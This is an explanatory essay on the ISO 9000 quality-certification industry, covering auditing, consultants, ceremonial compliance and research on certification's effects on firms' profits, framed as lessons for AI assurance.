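# What the ISO 9000 certification industry can teach AI assurance and AI governance training

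## What is quality certification, and how did ISO 9000 turn it into an industry?

ISO 9000 is a family of international standards for how organisations manage quality. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental body in Geneva, first published it in 1987. An organisation that meets the requirements of ISO 9001, the most widely used standard in the family, can pay an outside firm to confirm this and issue a certificate. An industry of advice, auditing and auditor training grew up around that certificate. Firms that now sell assurance about artificial intelligence have adopted much of the same system, including a similarly structured standard, ISO/IEC 42001, so the history of ISO 9000 is a useful guide to how their own industry may develop.

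ISO 9001 is a management-system standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, but not for how good its products are. *Making Sense of Organizational Isomorphism* (Kwok, 1996), a sociology thesis on Hong Kong firms, described it as a policy about production procedures rather than products. A laboratory that tests a valve, for example, puts it under pressure and reports whether it leaks. An auditor who visits the valve's maker checks whether anyone has calibrated the pressure gauge, whether the operators work from the current drawing, and what the firm did about the last complaint.

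Buyers have good reason to want the auditor's kind of evidence, because a laboratory test covers only the samples tested, while a buyer who orders parts for years ahead cares about parts that nobody has made yet. But the auditor does not test whether the product works. An old joke in the trade describes a certified manufacturer that makes concrete life jackets exactly to specification. The joke is a little unfair, since ISO 9001 also requires firms to find out what customers need and whether they got it, though the auditor checks only that the firm has a way of finding out.

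### From a customer's letter to a certificate on the wall

An imaginary firm with sixty employees machines valve parts for pump makers. Its largest customer writes that from next year it will buy only from suppliers with an ISO 9001 certificate. The customer could instead send its own people to inspect the factory, which is called a second-party audit. Large purchasers did this for decades, but a valve maker with twenty customers may then receive twenty inspections a year, and each customer has to employ inspectors. A third-party audit is done by a body that is neither the supplier nor the customer, so one visit can stand in for all twenty.

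The firm first buys the standard itself, a short document sold by ISO and national standards bodies. ISO technical committee 176, made up of volunteers from industry, consultancies, certifiers and government, writes it. ISO does not certify firms, issue certificates or control the bodies that do, as it explained in its survey of certificates for 2005 (ISO, 2006). The standard does not require firms to seek a certificate, so a firm can follow ISO 9001 for its own benefit without ever bringing in an outside auditor. The valve maker, however, needs a certificate because its customer wants one.

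Few firms of sixty people employ anyone who has read such a standard, so the valve maker hires a consultant, who compares its practices with the requirements and helps write the missing procedures. The company also sends its quality manager on a course. It then has to work under the new system for some months, carry out internal audits and hold a formal management review, because the outside auditor will need records to examine.

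The valve maker now needs a certification body, the firm that audits an organisation against the standard and issues the certificate (Americans say "registrar"). It asks several for quotations and picks one. The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the documents and judges whether the valve maker is ready. In the second, the auditor spends some days on site, talking to staff, watching the work and sampling records. If the procedure calls for gauges to be calibrated yearly and one is three months overdue, the auditor writes up a nonconformity. A major nonconformity holds up the certificate until the valve maker has corrected it; for a minor one, a credible plan of correction is usually enough. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. The valve maker displays it in reception, with the sites and activities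 it covers listed in small print.

The certificate is valid for three years. In each of the first two years, the auditor returns for a surveillance audit, a shorter visit that samples only part of the system. Before the third year ends, the firm goes through a fuller recertification audit, and the cycle begins again. ISO's 2022 survey used the same three-year period, counting a certificate as valid if a certifier had issued it in 2022 or the previous two years and it was still in force on 31 December 2022.

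The pump maker has probably never heard of the certification body named on the certificate, so an accreditation body checks whether certification bodies are competent and impartial. This is usually a national organisation, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), whose assessors examine certification bodies' files and accompany their auditors on some visits. Accreditation bodies also assess one another under an international agreement, on the principle "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) has run these arrangements since 1 January 2026, according to UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026). It replaced two older bodies, including the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which had overseen the certification of management systems. But accreditation is voluntary in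 many countries, so a company can issue ISO 9001 certificates without it, and a customer who does not know which logo to look for will hardly notice the difference.

The valve maker supplies nearly all the money in this chain. It pays for the standard, the consultant, the course and the certification body, which in turn pays the accreditation body out of its fees. The customer, whose letter started the process and who will rely on the result, pays nothing directly. In this auditee-pays model, the organisation under audit chooses its auditor and pays the bill, which creates an obvious conflict of interest.

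### From defence contracts to a world standard

Quality certification grew out of military purchasing. After the Second World War, defence ministries began to require documented quality systems from their suppliers, since inspecting every engine or shell on delivery was expensive and often too late to help. Large civilian purchasers in Britain later set their own rules, and suppliers complained about the overlapping assessments. In 1979 the British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 5750, a common standard that any purchaser could name in a contract. BSI also sold the service of certifying that suppliers met it.

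A British government white paper of 1982 treated standards and quality as a remedy for weak competitiveness abroad, and a National Quality Campaign followed in 1983. From 1988 the Department of Trade and Industry's Enterprise Initiative paid half the cost of a short consultancy project in a small or medium-sized firm, and two thirds in some poorer areas. Quality was one of the subjects a firm could choose. The government was therefore subsidising the private market in quality consultants just as the standard went international.

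ISO modelled its 1987 series closely on BS 5750. A firm could seek certification to one of three standards: ISO 9001 if it designed and made its products, ISO 9002 if it only made and installed them, and ISO 9003 if it needed assurance only for final inspection and testing. The 2000 edition merged all three into ISO 9001.

ISO 9000 came at a good time for the European Community, which was working towards a single market by the end of 1992 and wanted its members to trust one another's inspections. Under its new rules, manufacturers of some regulated products could use an audited quality system as part of their proof of conformity. Most goods didn't need one, but many exporters in America and Asia came to believe that they couldn't sell in Europe without a certificate, and certifiers and consultants had little reason to correct them. *ISO's Increasingly Common Denominators* (1999) reports that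 adoption was still largely confined to western Europe at the start of 1993. The number of certificates grew tenfold within the decade.

Much of the remaining growth in certification came through supply chains. ISO 9001 sets requirements for how a firm selects and checks its suppliers, and the easiest way to satisfy an auditor on that point is to keep a file of the suppliers' certificates. A certified valve maker therefore has a reason to ask for a certificate from the foundry that casts its blanks. Some industries went further. The three big American carmakers wrote QS-9000, which added their own requirements to the whole of ISO 9001, and imposed it on their suppliers. Lawrence Eicher, then ISO's Secretary-General, saw nothing improper in this. He told the columnist Amy Zuckerman in a 1990s interview that a purchaser could add what it liked to a business relationship, and that the carmakers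 had agreed to pay ISO a copyright fee for the text (Zuckerman, in *Larry Eicher on ISO 9000*).

None of these pressures depends on whether the standard improves anything. Practitioners in Hong Kong attributed its popularity to trade restrictions, market forces and promotion by professional groups, but Kwok thought this explanation was incomplete. Managers also had their own uses for the standard. A certificate was a signal to buyers, and written procedures helped to settle quarrels between departments, protect people from blame when something went wrong, and take skill and discretion out of jobs. A standard can spread widely for reasons like these, so its spread is weak evidence that it works.

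### How many certificates?

The oil company Mobil began counting certificates in 1990, and ISO took over the survey in 1996, according to Harmes-Liedtke's *QI Data* (2020). The figures below come from several editions of the survey. Those up to 2002 are from ISO's own series, those for 2003 and 2005 are from ISO's 2005 survey, and the one for 2016 is from ISO (2017). The source for 2019 is *QI Data*, for 2023 and 2024 it is *ISO Survey 2024*, a digest by the certification firm Global STD, and for 2025 it is Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026).

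| Date | Certificates worldwide | Break in the count |
|---|---|---|
| January 1993 | 27,816 | |
| December 1995 | 127,349 | |
| December 1998 | 271,847 | |
| December 2002 | 561,747 | |
| December 2003 | 497,919 | 2000 edition only; the older editions had just expired |
| December 2005 | 776,608 | |
| December 2016 | 1,106,356 | |
| December 2019 | 883,521 | New questions to certifiers from 2018 |
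| December 2023 | 837,978 | No figures from China |
| December 2024 | 1,474,118 | China included again, with 651,851 |
| December 2025 | 1,611,729 | |

Hardly any of the fall and rise that the column shows after the industry's boom really happened. The figures drop by a fifth in the late 2010s and then nearly double in two years.

For most of its history, ISO's survey relied on voluntary replies from certification bodies, and some did not respond. Because these bodies were commercial rivals that could use the figures to compare their market positions, ISO kept each body's return secret and refused requests for market shares. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a country's total had changed because firms gave up their certificates or because one large certifier had stopped replying. ISO admitted to estimates, retrospective corrections and some double counting, and wrote that the survey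 "has never pretended to academic rigour". It also warned that the count might omit certificates from bodies outside the IAF's system of accreditation, so the survey cannot show how many doubtful certificates are in circulation.

ISO also changed how it counted certificates. The total dropped in 2003 because the transition from the 1994 editions of ISO 9001, 9002 and 9003 ended on 15 December that year, and from then on ISO counted only certificates to the 2000 edition. Another change came during the fall after 2016. As Harmes-Liedtke explains, one certificate can cover a company with many factories, and certifiers had been mixing up certificates and sites in their returns, so from 2018 ISO asked for the two numbers separately. The lower figures are probably more accurate, which would mean that the earlier total of over a million was too high by an unknown amount.

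Kline's *ISO 9001 Certification Number* attributes the 2023 collapse to China, which reported no certificates that year for reasons nobody gave. The article puts the world total at 827,048, but it also describes a fall of 428,000, or 33.8 percent, which implies a total of about 838,000, in line with the figure in the table. When China reported again in 2024, the total rose by 76 percent. Outside China, the 2024 total was 822,267, about 2 percent lower than the year before.

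The survey still gives a rough outline. Its faults are small compared with the tenfold increase in certificates through the 1990s. The business has since shifted towards China, which held 143,823 certificates in 2005 and 651,851 in 2024. That rise makes up nearly three quarters of the world's increase between those dates. Over the same period, the United States fell from 44,270 to 28,783. Certification is now a large industry in China. GMT8 Press' *The statistical data on China's certification, accreditation, inspection, and testing* (2026) reports 1,214 certification bodies with a combined revenue of 59.1 billion yuan in 2025. That revenue covers every kind of certification, including products, and works out at roughly 13,000 yuan a year for each valid certificate.

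ISO 9001 has also become the template for many other management-system standards, including those for the environment, information security, workplace safety and preventing bribery. Global ACI's survey found more than 3.28 million valid certificates at the end of 2025 across all the standards it covered. That edition was the first to include ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI.

### What the consultants sold

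A consultant usually reached the valve maker before the auditor did, and often had more influence than the auditor on what the audit would find. The consultant typically began with a gap analysis, which compared the firm's practice with the standard clause by clause. The rest of the package covered the quality manual and its supporting procedures, staff briefings, internal audits, and often a practice audit shortly before the certification body arrived. Some consultants also sat in on the certification audit. By 2001 the trade was big enough for an American magazine, Quality Digest, to print a buyer's guide to it. The magazine's *Today's Specials* lists the consulting guide in the same issue as the news that the world total had passed 400,000 certificates.

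Firms wanted very different things from ISO 9000 consultants. Some wanted to be taught to run the quality system themselves. Others wanted the certificate by a certain date and accepted the consultant's stock manual with their own name typed in. Because nobody in the firm had written that manual, it was easy to ignore between audits.

Marimon Viadiu and Cristóbal Fransi studied the client's side in *A study of the ISO 9000 certification process* (2005), using a sample of companies in Catalonia that had obtained certificates between 1997 and 1999 with a consultancy's help. They used the companies' answers to group them statistically into three types. Those that got the most out of the project regarded certification as one more step towards total quality management, a broader programme of continuous improvement then in fashion. Companies that were sceptical about ISO 9000 were more likely to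 think poorly of the consultant's work too. Clients' views of the service fell into three factors, of which they rated "human quality" highest and "scheduling" lowest.

The link between scepticism and dissatisfaction could run either way. Sceptical managers may rate their consultants lower, and poor consultants may turn willing managers into sceptics. Marimon Viadiu and Cristóbal Fransi also sampled only companies that had obtained a certificate, and they measured satisfaction with the consultants' service, not whether the companies' products improved. Still, the pattern fits a trade in which the customer's motive matters a good deal, since much the same service could start a reform in one company and be a formality in another.

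Consultants also had repeat business because ISO revises the standard. The latest edition, ISO 9001:2026, came out on 16 September 2026, and Global ACI (2026) allows three years to move to it. According to the certification company DNV in *ISO 9001 revision*, certifiers may issue new certificates only to the new edition from 31 March 2028, and certificates to the 2015 edition lapse after 30 September 2029. More than a million organisations will have to revisit their documents by then, and many will pay for help. Kline says that ISO's national members voted against a major revision four times before approving one on the fifth vote, and that some of the consultants who helped to write the standard resisted a machine-readable version because they feared losing work. Kline is a critic of the system and gives no source for either story. Even so, people who sell advice on the standard also sit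 on the committee that writes it, so the commercial interest is real.

Alongside the consultants, course providers sold training, mainly the lead-auditor course. This was typically five days of lectures and role-play on how to plan an audit, question staff, word a nonconformity and run the closing meeting, ending with an examination. The buyers were would-be auditors at certification bodies, consultants who wanted a credential for their business cards, and quality managers like the valve maker's, who wanted to know what the auditor would look for. Passing did not by itself make anyone a lead auditor, because the professional registers, of which the British-based International Register of Certificated Auditors was the best known, also required work experience and a log of real audits. But anyone could buy the course certificate in a week, and certification bodies also sold the courses. It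 was unclear how much people with these credentials knew. In TrainingZone's *ISO 9000 malpractice and dishonesty?*, Jim Wade of the Business Improvement Network, a British quality forum, pointed to a high failure rate among professionals who sat an examination on the 2000 edition, but did not give the figure.

### Eicher's warning and the reply

ISO's name was on every certificate, but it had no say over any of them. Eicher had told Zuckerman in their interview that ISO had no regulatory power and did not want any, and that it advised accreditation bodies but did not check on them. There were 32 national accreditation bodies at the time, each with its own version of the system. ISO was drafting common criteria, including a rule that nobody should act as both consultant and registrar, but the only penalty Eicher could point to was losing the right to use a logo.

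In November 2001, Eicher opened a meeting of ISO's committee on conformity assessment in Geneva and told more than a hundred delegates that some certification bodies were acting without integrity. TrainingZone's *ISO 9000 community urged to 'police itself'* reported that ISO regularly received complaints about companies getting certificates they did not deserve, without a proper audit. Other complaints were about certification bodies that offered to write a company's quality manual and then sold it the certificate, or that claimed an approval from ISO that ISO had never given to anyone. Eicher told the delegates "You need to police yourselves", warning that the profession risked looking like a band of "charlatans".

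Eicher gave no numbers, and complaints are a poor measure of how common a practice is. UKAS denied any malpractice among the certifiers it had accredited, but conceded that the new 2000 edition posed "a very real challenge" to the competence of certification bodies and their auditors. Wade's experience pointed to weak auditing more than to fraud. He wrote for TrainingZone that in nearly five years of running the network he had often come across certified organisations that failed basic requirements. Many had no quality objectives, which undermines the purpose of a quality system. Wade knew of no dishonesty in these cases and wondered whether the assessors did not understand what they were assessing.

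The angriest reply came from Stephen Feltham, who spoke for a private accreditor outside the official system that competed with UKAS. TrainingZone published it in full as *Comments from the Accreditation Service for Certifying Bodies (Europe)*. Feltham argued that the newcomers Eicher called charlatans were entrepreneurs who had found customers because the established certifiers served industry so badly. Purchasers, above all in Britain, had come under pressure to make ISO 9000 a condition of tendering, he said, and any sensible businessman would meet such a condition as cheaply as possible. He wrote that "money is behind this issue" and called the official network of mutual recognition agreements a "closed shop" that might even breach competition rules.

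Feltham also had money at stake, because his organisation depended for its income on the certifiers Eicher wanted to drive out, and he played down the worst charges. He admitted that some people had written a firm's manual and then certified it, but did not think this was much of a problem. His countercharge, which is harder to dismiss, was that reputable certification bodies that would never write a client's manual were selling the same clients training courses and gap analyses. A firm that needed its certificate to keep a contract was in no position to refuse. Feltham wanted less policing. He thought that if purchasers stopped insisting on certificates, firms would adopt the standard only where they found it useful, and that if few did, the profession would have to ask itself why.

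## Did certified firms change how they worked?

Some did, and others hardly changed. Researchers who interviewed staff at certified organisations found that the standard had changed daily work in some of them. In others, daily work carried on as before, and people updated the paperwork before each audit and ignored it for the rest of the year. Scholars call this ceremonial compliance, or decoupling. Both kinds of organisation hold the same certificate. Feltham's explanation, that firms get the certificate as cheaply as they can, covers only part of this.

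### The theory of ceremonial compliance

John Meyer and Brian Rowan, two sociologists at Stanford, set out the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), ten years before ISO 9000. Field researchers kept finding that people in organisations broke the rules, that many decisions were never carried out, and that inspection was too vague to control much. These findings conflicted with the view of most theorists at the time, that organisations have departments, written procedures and reporting lines because these coordinate complicated work. They also made it hard to explain why organisations had so much formal structure.

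Meyer and Rowan thought organisations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy. Modern societies come to regard certain structures, such as a safety department, a personnel office or a medical service for workers, as the proper way to run an organisation. Meyer and Rowan called these beliefs myths, meaning that people take a structure's value for granted without looking at its results. An organisation that also adopts the structure can defend its conduct and get contracts and loans more easily, and without it would look negligent to customers, insurers and the courts. No Smoking signs, for example, protect a company from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them. Economic forecasts reassure investors even if nobody reads them, and if the plan fails, managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. Kwok's Hong Kong managers likewise valued written procedures partly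 as protection from blame.

A structure adopted for these reasons can interfere with the work, because general rules have to cover conditions that vary between workplaces. Suppose the valve maker's new manual, adapted from a consultant's stock text, requires a supervisor to sign before anyone changes a machine setting, but the night shift has no supervisor. The firm could refuse to have such a rule and risk losing its certificate and its largest customer. It could enforce the rule and lose half a night's production whenever a setting drifts. It could admit that the manual does not describe how the factory runs, or promise to reform the system next year, but either would concede that the present system is not valid. Meyer and Rowan considered much the same four choices and found each only a partial solution.

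Instead, they argued, organisations keep the structure separate from the work. At the valve maker, the manual stays as it is, the operator changes the setting at two in the morning, and a supervisor signs the form at eight. The valves come out right and the records are complete. This can happen without anyone at the firm deciding to deceive anyone.

This arrangement depends on good faith. People assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and they overlook anomalies and avoid awkward questions. Inspection threatens this because it can expose the gap, so organisations try to minimise inspection or turn it into a ritual. Outsiders often cooperate. Meyer and Rowan named accrediting agencies among the bodies that accept credentials at face value, because this is more stable and certain than relying on inspection. In the ISO 9000 trade, this would mean that nobody has to fool the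 pump maker, because it only wants a certificate for its supplier file, however the night shift works.

Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence that ceremony produces is "in no way fraudulent", because people committed to an organisation also work informally to make things come out right. They took no position on whether organisations that comply ceremonially are less effective overall. Under their theory, a valve maker could comply ceremonially and still make excellent valves.

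The theory may fit manufacturing less well, because its main examples were schools, hospitals and public agencies, whose results are hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan placed organisations on a continuum, with schools towards one end and, at the other, producers whose output customers can easily evaluate and whose success often depends on efficiency. They thought even large carmakers had less protection than a school district, because a customer can inspect each car. A valve maker belongs near the producers' end, since a pump maker will notice a valve that leaks. But the pump maker can't test the valve maker's management reviews or document control in the same way. If the theory is right, ceremony in a factory should therefore be most common in the parts of the standard that have least to do with the product.

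*Decoupling of a management standard* (Georgiev and Georgiev, 2023) compared 21 Bulgarian organisations certified to the 2008 edition of ISO 9001. It found that managers left particular requirements undone, mainly those on top management's commitment and on documented information, rather than ignoring the whole standard. The organisations had formally adopted these requirements, and their certifiers had confirmed that they met them. A comparison of cases in one country can't establish a general rule, but these are roughly the areas where one would expect a gap between certification and practice.

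### Cramming for the audit

Olivier Boiral, a management researcher at Université Laval, interviewed people in 60 certified organisations in Quebec, with 60 interviews in all, to examine how organisations get through the audit (*ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?*, 2012). Boiral compared many of them to students who want the degree and not the learning, and who find out what will be in the exam, study hard in the last week and forget most of it afterwards. Meyer and Rowan had earlier made a similar point about schools, which they said "produce students, not learning".

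Interviewees described a rush of paperwork before the auditor arrived. At the valve maker, the quality manager might spend the fortnight before the visit chasing overdue calibrations, closing old complaints and writing up a management review that took ten minutes. This does some good, because the gauges get calibrated, if only once a year. But the records make it look to the auditor as if the firm uses the system regularly, when it may have used it for only two weeks.

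The way audits were run made cramming a sensible strategy. A typical audit in Boiral's study lasted two or three days, about one percent of a working year, and the questions were predictable because they followed a published standard. The organisation also knew the date in advance, and more than a third of the interviewees connected the audit's success with this notice. Unannounced audits are an obvious remedy, though they have drawbacks of their own.

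None of the 60 said that the audit had gone badly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Boiral studied only certified organisations, which excludes any that failed and gave up, and because an audit can also go well when the system works. The result does suggest that the audit was seldom an unpleasant surprise, even for organisations that prepared at the last moment. If nearly every organisation that prepares can pass, passing is little evidence of how an organisation works when it is not preparing.

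Boiral found that outright deception was uncommon, because organisations rarely needed it. A firm that knows the audit date and can guess the questions can put its records in order beforehand and answer truthfully for three days. The evidence the auditor sees, such as calibration stickers and signed reviews, is genuine. Ceremonial compliance therefore differs from the trade in fake certificates, where nobody has carried out a proper audit, and it is also harder to stop. A certification body can dismiss an auditor who takes bribes and withdraw a certificate from a client that forges records, but it has no similar grounds for acting against a client that was ready for the visit.

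### Enthusiasts, dissidents and people who went along

Boiral (2003), in *ISO 9000*, had studied the same subject from the employees' side almost ten years earlier. Because certification is a business, people have reasons to praise it at work, so Boiral held almost 50 interviews with managers and employees outside the workplace. Many interviewees criticised the system, and their support for it was often superficial.

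Boiral sorted the interviewees into three groups by their opinions. Quality enthusiasts believed in the standard and told the kind of success story about it that managers tell about quality programmes in general. Ceremonial integrators went along with the system without much conviction, dissidents rejected it, and neither group shared the enthusiasts' story. Boiral described certification as a rite of passage that each group approached with different strategies.

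The groups consist of people rather than firms, and one firm may well contain all three. The valve maker's quality manager could be an enthusiast while the machinists regard the system as form-filling. A researcher who sends each company one questionnaire, addressed to the quality manager, will hear mostly from the person with the most reason to praise the system. Heras-Saizarbitoria (2011), in *Internalization of ISO 9000*, criticized most of the research up to that time for relying on managers' opinions alone.

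*ISO 9000* (Boiral and Roy, 2007) later made the classification finer, using the motives behind certification to define four groups. It kept the enthusiasts and the dissidents but divided the middle into "ISO integrators" and "ritual integrators". The change was sensible, because people can go along with a standard in different ways. Someone who uses the system mainly because a customer requires it differs from someone who only makes a show of using it for the auditor.

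### Did the pressure come from customers or from inside the firm?

*Symbolic adoption of ISO 9000 in small and medium-sized enterprises* (2015), by Iñaki Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral, traced symbolic adoption more to circumstances inside the firm than to an effort to adapt to outside pressure. The study drew on 65 long interviews with general managers, middle managers and employees in eight small and medium-sized Spanish firms, all of which had worked with the standard for a long time. Its finding differs from the usual reading of Meyer and Rowan, on which ceremony is a response to outside pressure: the customer demands a certificate, and a firm that sees no use for the system supplies the appearance of one.

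If most firms in an industry face much the same demand for a certificate, that demand can explain why they get one but not why only some of them use the system. That difference has to come from something that varies between the firms. The Spanish interviews also suggested that the standard's requirements are general enough for firms to apply them very differently in their daily work, even when their certificates and their optimistic talk are similar.

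Two 2011 publications report this finding, but they probably describe the same fieldwork and should count as one study. *An empirical study on the ceremonial adoption of ISO 9000* (Heras Saizarbitoria, 2011) reported it for eight Basque organisations, using interviews and participant observation. *Internalization of ISO 9000* also rests on 65 interviews, along with 139 field consultations and 240 documents. The study is thorough, because observation and documents give some check on what people say in interviews.

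Evidence from China suggests that customers do influence how certified firms work, at least when they keep monitoring them. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed ISO 9000-certified firms there for *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards* (2006) and found that firms chose their level of compliance strategically, based on what their customers preferred, how closely those customers monitored them, and what sanctions they expected from customers if they fell short. The survey can't fully separate cause from effect, since demanding customers may also pick suppliers that already run good systems.

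The Spanish and Chinese findings can be reconciled because customers can exert two sorts of pressure. If the pump maker asks for a certificate once and files it, the valve maker has a reason to get certified. The valve maker has a reason to run the system when the pump maker visits the factory, asks what happened after the last faulty batch and is willing to change supplier. Suppliers in Christmann and Taylor's study complied more fully where customers kept monitoring them, which is awkward for an industry that sells certificates as a substitute for customers' own inspections.

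It is less clear whether companies that seek certification as a step towards wider improvement, like the Catalan clients who got the most out of their consultants, go on to use the standard more seriously. Erlantz Allur and colleagues tested something close to this in *Internalization of ISO 9001* (2014), using survey answers from the same 110 Spanish organisations, all early adopters, in 1999 and 2011. Those that had adopted the standard for internal reasons had absorbed it no more deeply by 2011 than the others, and they reported no greater benefits.

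This is not so surprising, because a lot can change in twelve years. An enthusiastic manager may retire, or a firm that wanted only the certificate may find that its complaints log is useful. The second survey also included only organisations that had survived and still answered questionnaires, which may have excluded some of the worst cases. *Internalization of ISO 9001* describes adoption as a changing process in which certification bodies play an important part. If that is right, what auditors ask for each year may matter more than what the managing director originally wanted.

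### Firms where the standard changed the work

Kurt Sandholtz's *Making Standards Stick* (2012) compares an initiative that stayed on paper with one that changed the work. It is a useful corrective to the interview studies that dwell on ceremony, because it shows that decoupling is only one possible outcome of introducing a standard and that an explanation has to account for both. Meyer and Rowan allowed for this in principle, since they thought all organisations had to coordinate real work as well as keep up appearances, but they wrote far more about appearances.

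Boiral's work supplies much of the evidence that certification was ceremonial, but it also reports real change. Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, studied nine Canadian organisations certified to ISO 14001, an environmental standard similar in structure to ISO 9001. Adopting the standard tended to produce ceremonial behaviour meant to make the organisation look compliant, but organisations that followed it rigorously often made real improvements. The requirements therefore had substance, and the problem was how organisations applied them. The 2011 answers in *Internalization of ISO 9001* also showed greater benefits in organisations that had absorbed the standard more deeply.

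The two outcomes seem to have depended on whether anyone needed the system to work between audits. This is an inference from several studies of different kinds, none of which tested it directly. In the Chinese survey, customers needed the system to work. In the Spanish firms, the reasons were internal. At the valve maker, for example, suppose faulty castings keep arriving from the foundry, and the quality manager uses the complaints log to show that they all come from one mould. People will then fill in the log without being told, because it saves them trouble. If the log exists only because a clause in the standard requires it, they will fill it in the week before the audit.

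This also means that a single firm can take some requirements seriously and treat others as a formality. The valve maker may use its complaints log every day but hold its management review purely for show, much as the Bulgarian organisations complied with some clauses and neglected others. In their review of the literature, Tari et al. (2020) note that certified organisations meet the requirements in different ways and to different degrees, but many studies record only whether an organisation has a certificate. The better studies use a set of questions to measure, on a scale, how far the standard has entered the organisation's practice.

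### How common was ceremonial compliance?

Nobody knows how many of the world's certified organisations pass their audits honestly without using their quality systems much. Interviews are a poor way to find out, because an estimate would require a representative sample. They are better at showing how something happens. A few well-described cases are enough to establish that an organisation can pass this way, and Boiral collected more than that.

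Boiral's 60 organisations were not a random sample of certified organisations. They were all in one Canadian province, and all had someone who agreed to talk. Even if the sample had been random, a finding of about a third in 60 interviews would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from roughly a fifth to nearly a half. On the same assumption, if none of the 60 said that their audit had gone badly, up to about 5 percent of all certified organisations might still say so. Also, an interviewee who did not mention the announced date may have thought it unimportant or may have been talking about something else, so "over a third" does not measure how many organisations depended on it.

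The evidence is likely to understate ceremony in some ways and overstate it in others. Quality managers have a professional interest in describing a system that works, which would lead to understatement. People with a grievance may be keener to talk to a researcher, particularly away from the office, which would lead to overstatement. Researchers who start from Meyer and Rowan are also looking for ceremony, so they may report decoupling when a machinist departs from a badly written procedure out of common sense.

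A better estimate would need a random sample of certificates and visits on ordinary working days, so that an observer could compare what people did then with what the auditor had seen. None of the studies described here did this.

The uncertainty matters when judging whether certification is worth having. Ferron Vilchez (2016) cites research by Aravind and Christmann in which certified firms that weakly implemented ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, performed no differently from firms that had never adopted it. Suppose the same held for quality, and ISO 9001 cut defects by 10 percent in certified firms that used it but had no effect in the rest. If half of all certified firms were ceremonial adopters, a comparison of certified with uncertified firms would show a 5 percent cut, understating the effect in firms that used the standard and overstating it in the others.

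## Did certification improve measurable results?

On average, certification raised profits and led plants to follow their procedures more closely. There is much less evidence that it made products better or safer. Firms that certified early seem to have gained more.

These effects are harder to measure than the example of the 5 percent cut in defects suggests. The example assumed that certified and uncertified firms were alike apart from the certificate, but they already differed before certification.

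### Why better firms hold more certificates

Certified firms may outperform uncertified ones because of which firms apply, rather than because certification improved them, which is known as the selection problem. For example, a valve maker that already calibrates its gauges and keeps its drawings up to date might need only a few months of paperwork to get an ISO 9001 certificate, while a disorganised competitor that would have to change nearly everything might not apply. A researcher who compared the two a year later would find fewer defects and higher profits at the certified firm, even if certification had changed nothing.

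Quality Magazine reported a study in which registered companies had better sales and profitability than unregistered ones, but had performed just as well before they registered. It attributed this to strong companies adopting the standard more often. The study was probably the one of Basque firms by Heras, Dick and Casadesús, which *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005) cites for the same result.

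In Corbett and colleagues' data, firms that later became certified were already more profitable two years before certification, when most would not yet have begun preparing. Their return on assets (operating income as a percentage of the value of a firm's assets) was 15.7 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for uncertified firms of similar size in the same industries. A researcher who simply compared certified and uncertified firms could mistakenly credit ISO 9000 with that three-point difference.

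Comparing each firm with its own past avoids this problem, but it can't separate the effect of the certificate from that of a boom or a recession. In the better studies, researchers therefore also match each certified firm with an uncertified one in the same industry that had similar earlier results, and compare how the two changed. If the valve maker's return rises from 12 to 13 percent while its match's falls from 12 to 10, the estimated effect is three percentage points, the difference between a one-point gain and a two-point loss.

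Matching accounts only for characteristics the researcher can observe. Suppose the valve maker sought its certificate because a new managing director arrived, and that director also replaced the old machines. If the matched firm kept its old director and machines, the researcher would wrongly attribute any gains from the new machines to the certificate. Assigning certificates to firms at random would solve this, but in the studies below, firms chose whether to seek certification.

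### Profits at listed American manufacturers

Corbett and colleagues tracked publicly traded American manufacturers from 1987 to 1997. Of 7,238 firms, 1,103 obtained at least one certificate in the 1990s, and 554 of those had adequate financial data and a suitable comparison firm. In the main comparison, that firm had to be in the same industry, have a return on assets within 10% of the certified firm's, and have between half and twice the certified firm's assets.

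The certified firms' return improved by 3.94 percentage points more than that of their matches from two years before certification to three years after, a difference equal to a quarter of the return they started with. Most of this came from lower costs. The cost of making the goods, as a share of sales, fell by 3.28 points more than at the matched firms. Sales also grew faster around the time of certification, but assets did too, so the firms got no lasting increase in sales per dollar of assets.

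In many cases, the gap opened because the uncertified firms' returns fell, while the certified firms' returns hardly rose. Corbett and colleagues concluded that ISO 9000 helped firms maintain their profitability more than raise it. They doubted that a public standard, which any competitor can buy, could give a firm a lasting advantage.

They also repeated the comparison using other matches, either the single closest firm or the average of all the firms that qualified.

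| Matched on industry and | Comparison with | Average gain, points | Median gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return and size | Closest firm | 3.94 | 2.58 |
| Return and size | All similar firms | 4.10 | 2.97 |
| Return only | Closest firm | 8.98 | 3.75 |
| Return only | All similar firms | 7.04 | 5.04 |
| Size only | Closest firm | 5.83 | 3.61 |
| Size only | All similar firms | 2.34 | 1.19 |

All six gains are statistically significant, but the largest average is nearly four times the smallest. Chance inflates the two estimates that match firms on return only. Certified firms had high returns, so their matches needed high returns too, and some uncertified firms qualified only because they had just had an unusually good year. When those firms' returns fell back to normal, the certified firms appeared to have gained on them. Corbett and colleagues found signs of this in the year before the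 matching year, when those matches had improved faster than the certified firms. Matching on size as well removed the problem. The certified firms then already appeared to be 0.74 points ahead of their matches, which is too little to explain the later gain.

The figure of 3.94 points comes from only 147 of the 554 firms, because the accounts stopped in 1997 and a firm needed a certificate by about 1994 to have a third year of results. For all 554, the gain by the year of certification was 2.1 points. After that, the average year-to-year change was close to zero. The increase from 2.1 to 3.9 therefore seems to come mostly from later adopters dropping out of the average rather than from certified firms continuing to improve. If so, the early adopters gained considerably more than the late ones.

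Even the smaller figure is large for a standard that requires firms to write down their procedures and follow them. Corbett and colleagues thought that other changes at the certified firms had probably contributed, and suggested that ISO 9000 may trigger improvement in firms that already have the capacity for it. They mention earlier studies in Brazil and Spain that found little or no financial effect. The American result is better evidence than most because the sample was large and the matching careful, but it covers only listed manufacturers in the standard's first decade.

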